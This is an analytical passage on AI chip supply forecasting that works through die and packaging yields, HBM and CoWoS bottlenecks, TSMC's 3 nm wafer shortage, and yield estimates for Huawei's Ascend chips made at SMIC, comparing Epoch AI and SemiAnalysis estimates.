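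| Die yield | Good dies out of 64 | D if defect-free | D if usable, r = 0.5 | D if usable, r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 26 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| 60% | 38 | 0.064 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| 70% | 45 | 0.045 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

If 60% is the defect-free yield, D is about 0.064, which is plausible for a process family that had reached about 0.1 in 2020. But a cost model should use the usable yield, because Nvidia can also sell repaired dies. If 60% is the usable yield, D would be 0.13 with r = 0.5 and 0.21 with r = 0.7, both worse than TSMC's 2020 figure. Speed and power losses could account for some of the difference. Otherwise 60% looks too low, and the repair model's 67% at D = 0.1 and r = 0.5 is a better central estimate.

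The difference hardly matters for Epoch AI's cost estimate. Raising the die yield from 60 to 67% lowers the cost of the two dies by about $100 and the cost of the whole B200 by about 2%. But the same change adds 12% to the number of good dies per wafer, so a yield assumption that is accurate enough for a cost estimate can be too rough for a supply forecast.

Packaging yield has a larger effect on the cost. Each failed package destroys about $3,800 of dies and memory, three-quarters of it memory. If the average loss is $1,000 per good B200, about 79% of packages must pass, which is close to the middle of Epoch AI's range. That seems low for a mature process, since Epoch AI puts CoWoS-S at 95 to 99% in a later model and CoWoS-L somewhat below it. A 79% yield better fits Blackwell's early production, when packaging yields were low, according to Epoch AI.

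With 19 pairs per wafer and 79% of packages passing, the model implies about 15 finished B200s per wafer. The number ranges from 8 with both yields at the bottom of their ranges to 21 with both at the top.

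## Turning wafers into a chip supply forecast

To get from chips sold to wafers used, Epoch AI divides by both die yield and packaging yield:

wafers = chips ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

For a two-die chip such as the B200, "dies per wafer" has to mean pairs of dies. Epoch AI infers the number of chips by dividing each designer's revenue by estimated prices, so the assumed yield doesn't affect that number. If the assumed die yield is too low, only the number of wafers is overestimated.

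A supply forecast starts from the wafers instead:

chips = wafers × (candidate dies ÷ dies per chip) × die yield × packaging yield

In this formula, any error in yield causes a proportional error in the chip count. Epoch AI derived its wafer estimates from chip counts using its own yields, so multiplying those estimates by the same yields only recovers the original chip counts. The match is not evidence that the yields are right.

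### A worked example

Suppose TSMC commits 100,000 wafers to a chip like the B200, with 64 candidate dies per wafer, two dies per package and a packaging yield of 90%. The table uses the low, central and high die yields from Epoch AI's B200 cost model. It then caps output at 1.2 million finished packages, the most that the supply of memory (HBM) allows.

| Die yield | Chips, if only wafers are scarce | Chips, if HBM is scarce too | Wafers needed with scarce HBM |
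|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.15 million | 1.15 million | 100,000 |
| 60% | 1.73 million | 1.20 million | 69,000 |
| 70% | 2.02 million | 1.20 million | 60,000 |

Raising the die yield from 40% to 70% adds 48,000 chips with the limit on HBM supply, compared with 860,000 if memory were unlimited. Once the yield passes 42%, HBM is the constraint, so a higher yield reduces the number of wafers needed but doesn't add chips.

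Packaging yield still matters, because every failed package destroys the memory inside it. At a 90% packaging yield, finishing 1.2 million packages takes enough HBM for 1.33 million attempts. If the yield rose to 95%, the same memory would be enough for 1.27 million finished packages. That gain of 67,000 is larger than the gain from raising die yield from 40% to 70%.

A forecast should therefore work out three numbers: the sets of good dies, the sets of HBM, and the packages that TSMC's CoWoS lines can assemble. The output is the smallest of the three multiplied by the packaging yield. The number of HBM sets depends on how much memory each product uses as well as how much the memory makers supply. A B200 carries 192 GB and its successor, the B300, 288 GB, so memory for 1.2 million B200s is enough for only 800,000 B300s.

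A supply forecast also has to account for the delay between TSMC finishing a wafer and the designer selling the chips. Epoch AI assumes this takes about ten weeks, so it assigns 77% of the wafers used for one quarter's sales to the previous quarter. The forecast is also for chips made, which can differ a lot from chips sold. Reuters reported that Nvidia held about 700,000 finished H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory, at the end of 2025.

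### Why Epoch AI's cross-checks barely test die yield

Epoch AI's component model, published in 2026, covers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Epoch AI assumed die yields of 50 to 85% and the packaging yields given earlier, and found that in 2025 the four companies used about 90% of the world's HBM, 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity and 10% of advanced logic wafers (the 3 and 5 nm families).

The logic share was about 12% in Epoch AI's earlier estimate, but both shares correspond to roughly 0.4 million wafers. The earlier estimate used a total supply of 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers, measured over a window that began in late 2024, when output was lower. The newer model's quarterly figures add up to 3.8 million for calendar 2025.

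Several outside figures agree with the model. One comes from Nvidia's write-down of $1.9 billion of H20s, a chip it designed for China, after the United States restricted their export in April 2025. Epoch AI divided that sum by its estimate of the cost of making an H20 and got 600,000 to 700,000 chips, the same range as independent reports of the number stranded.

This is a good test of the total cost but a very poor test of the die yield. A count of 650,000 implies about $2,920 per chip. If the H20's die is the same size as the H100's and a wafer costs $17,500, the die accounts for $456 of that at a yield of 60%. Cutting the yield to 40% adds $228 to the cost of the chip, and raising it to 85% saves $134. The write-down would correspond to 603,000 chips at the lower yield and 681,000 at the higher one, so the test can't rule out any yield between 40 and 85%.

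Logic is a small part of overall spending on chip components. Of the $52.1 billion that the four designers spent on these components in 2025, Epoch AI attributes $7.0 billion to logic and $31.5 billion to HBM.

The other checks don't test die yield. Epoch AI's figure of 187,000 CoWoS wafers for Nvidia in 2024 is close to JP Morgan's 192,000, and its estimate that Nvidia bought 69% of HBM by value in 2025 is close to TrendForce's 68%, but the formulas for CoWoS and HBM include packaging yield, not die yield. For logic, Epoch AI's estimates of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2025 are 4 to 13% above SemiAnalysis's, depending on the quarter. That comparison tests the wafer price, since Epoch AI calculates the output by dividing TSMC's revenue by an assumed price.

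Another way to check the model is to count the random draws in which the four designers use more of a component than the world produced. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, which presents the data, puts the chance of this at about 5% for HBM in 2025 and near zero for CoWoS. The designers used so little of the logic supply that their use wouldn't exceed it at any reasonable yield.

Epoch AI's main conclusion, that packaging and memory were the likely bottlenecks in 2024 and 2025, doesn't depend on an accurate die yield. If the true average were 40% and the model had used 60%, the logic share would rise from 10% to 15%, still far below the shares of HBM and CoWoS. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates suggest that the constraint moved from packaging to memory. The four designers' share of CoWoS capacity fell from 99% in the first quarter of 2025 to 84% in the fourth, while their share of HBM rose to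 97%.

The four AI chip designers used a small share of TSMC's 3 nm wafers, but that doesn't prove they could have bought more. Apple alone probably used more than all four combined, and TSMC can't simply take wafers away from such a large customer.

### The shortage of 3 nm wafers

By March 2026, there was good reason to think wafers had become the constraint on AI chip supply. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a SemiAnalysis article (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), calls TSMC's 3 nm capacity one of the biggest limits on AI chips, if not the biggest. Nvidia's Blackwell uses the 5 nm family, but its successor, Rubin, uses 3 nm. Google and Amazon were moving their own AI chips to 3 nm at about the same time, and phone and laptop chips already occupied much of the capacity.

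Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will take just under 60% of 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These figures are compatible with Epoch AI's 10%, which covers an earlier year, includes the larger 5 nm family in the supply, and leaves out the server processors and networking chips that SemiAnalysis counts as AI demand. TSMC can't increase output quickly because it has run out of cleanroom space and has to build more before it can install machines. SemiAnalysis expects the shortfall to last two years.

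The evidence since then mostly supports this. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026), citing supply-chain sources in June, put 3 nm capacity at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month, well above the 133,000 that Epoch AI's figures imply for late 2025. Yet TSMC still couldn't fill its orders and was planning to raise prices by up to 15%. In July, TSMC said on its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it planned three more 3 nm factories and was converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm.

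By October it had added a fourth, in Tainan, due to start production in the first half of 2028. In *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account of that month's earnings call, 张 reports that chief executive C.C. Wei said TSMC does not normally add capacity to a process once it has reached its target. On the same call, TSMC predicted that supply would be even tighter in 2027, according to the Korean report *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (박, 2026).

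Wei told analysts in January that cloud companies had told him "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck" (TSMC, 2026). That is weak evidence on its own, because TSMC has an interest in talking up demand. TSMC's decision to break with its usual practice and build four more factories is much better evidence, because it would lose a great deal of money if the demand weren't there.

The evidence doesn't establish that wafers are the only limit. Chiam and colleagues thought in March that the CoWoS packaging shortage was easing, but Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, found packaging still in short supply in September. Memory is also scarce. Epoch AI notes in a later study of Huawei that Nvidia is cutting the memory specifications of its 2027 flagship because of cost and limited supply. Chiam and colleagues also found that profit margins on ordinary memory had caught up with those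 on HBM, which gives memory makers less reason than before to make more HBM.

Die yield probably matters much more for 3 nm chips in 2026 than it did for AI chips in 2025. How much more depends on whether HBM runs out first, which outsiders can't yet tell.

### How many chips SemiAnalysis expects from a wafer

SemiAnalysis's article also gives a rare published conversion from 3 nm wafers to AI chips. Phone makers were due to start 437,000 3 nm wafers in 2026. The article estimates that if weak phone sales freed 25% of these for AI, they would produce about 0.7 million more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7 chips, provided the memory and packaging were available.

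A quarter of 437,000 is about 109,000 wafers, so the conversion implies roughly 6 Rubins or 14 TPUs per wafer. In the worked example above, a wafer gives 17 finished chips at a die yield of 60% and 11 to 12 at 40%. The TPU figure falls inside that range, though TPU dies may differ in size from those in the example. The Rubin figure is far below it, and if defects caused the whole gap, the die yield would be about 22%.

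SemiAnalysis doesn't give the reason, but the most likely one is that the figure covers more silicon than the GPU itself. Nvidia also uses 3 nm for the processor that accompanies Rubin and for the switch chips that connect the GPUs. If SemiAnalysis counts a share of those chips toward each Rubin, a GPU uses more of a wafer than its compute dies alone.

The extra silicon probably isn't the full explanation. At a die yield of 60%, it would have to take up 1.7 times as much wafer area as the compute dies, which seems like a lot. At 40%, it would need only 0.8 times as much. A combination of extra silicon and a yield below that of the mature 5 nm family fits better than either alone.

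Using the B200's 17 chips per wafer for Rubin would give 1.9 million extra GPUs from the same phone wafers, while SemiAnalysis expects 0.7 million. That error is far larger than the effect of assuming a die yield of 67% instead of 60%.

### Huawei and SMIC

Yields are much lower for Huawei's Ascend processors, China's main alternative to Nvidia's. US export controls have pushed Huawei towards SMIC, China's leading foundry. SMIC has to make advanced chips without extreme ultraviolet lithography, and this makes defects more likely.

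The best-known yield figure is 20% for the Ascend 910B at SMIC, reported by the Korean newspaper Chosun Biz. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* notes that machine translations of the Korean article differ. In some, four out of five chips are unusable, while in others, four out of five contain a defect, and many of those could still be sold with some cores switched off. Tom's Hardware considers the second reading more likely because a total yield of 20% would make the chip uneconomic to produce.

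The two readings of the 20% figure imply very different defect densities. The 910B's die measures about 665 mm², if it is the same as the two dies in the later 910C. Under the Poisson model, a defect-free yield of 20% then means a defect density of 0.24 per cm². If 20% is instead the usable yield and half the die is repairable, the density is 0.48 per cm². Both are far higher than the 0.1 per cm² that TSMC's 5 nm process had reached in 2020.

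Huawei's next design, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 mm² in place of the 910C's two of 665 mm². Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason, since many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC while the 950 relies on SMIC. At an assumed defect density of 0.3 per cm², the smaller size would raise the share of defect-free dies from 14% to 30%. A wafer also fits about 137 of the smaller dies, compared with 77 of the larger ones. Each wafer would therefore yield 41 defect-free dies instead of 10, enough for 20 chips instead of 5.

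Each chip has 40% less silicon, so computing power increases less than the number of chips. The increase in chips also depends on defects falling at random. If they cluster (the negative binomial model with α = 2), the share of chips without defects rises only from 25% to 39%.

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) argued in SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that high-bandwidth memory (HBM), rather than the supply of dies, would limit how many Ascends Huawei could sell. Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC in breach of export controls, which carried it through 2024 and 2025 while SMIC expanded. SMIC's advanced capacity was due to reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. Even at a yield of 20%, that could supply dies for 5.5 million 910Cs a year if SMIC made nothing else. SemiAnalysis's estimate was over 5 million, given enough HBM.

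HBM was much scarcer. China had accumulated about 13 million stacks from abroad, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, and Patel and colleagues expected this stockpile to run out by the end of 2025. They forecast that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, would produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips. At a 20% yield, the dies for 300,000 910Cs would take about 5% of SMIC's advanced capacity. Halving the yield would raise that to 11% without changing the number of finished chips, which HBM would still limit.

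Epoch AI's later estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascends, five times as many. The Wall Street Journal has reported the same total as Huawei's own expectation. On its face this is a bad miss for SemiAnalysis, but Epoch AI's breakdown shows where the extra chips come from:

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
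| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM almost exactly match SemiAnalysis's prediction, although the prediction looks slightly more accurate than it was because Epoch AI assumes a version of the 950DT with less memory than the 910C. SemiAnalysis underestimated the alternatives to Chinese HBM. The foreign stockpile lasted longer than it expected, and Huawei built half its year's output with slower memory, which SemiAnalysis had dismissed as unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei used this memory in a chip specialised for reading prompts, which needs less memory bandwidth than writing the answer.

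SemiAnalysis correctly predicted that memory would be the constraint, but its total was still far too low. Yield played little part in the error. At 41 good dies per wafer, all the 950s in Epoch AI's estimate would need about 4,300 wafers a month, or 7% of SMIC's advanced capacity. With 665 mm² dies, they would need 28%, so the smaller die mainly frees SMIC wafers for phone chips and other customers.

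Chinese HBM is the least certain part of the estimate. In *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, Downing (2026) reported in late November that no Chinese maker was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source.
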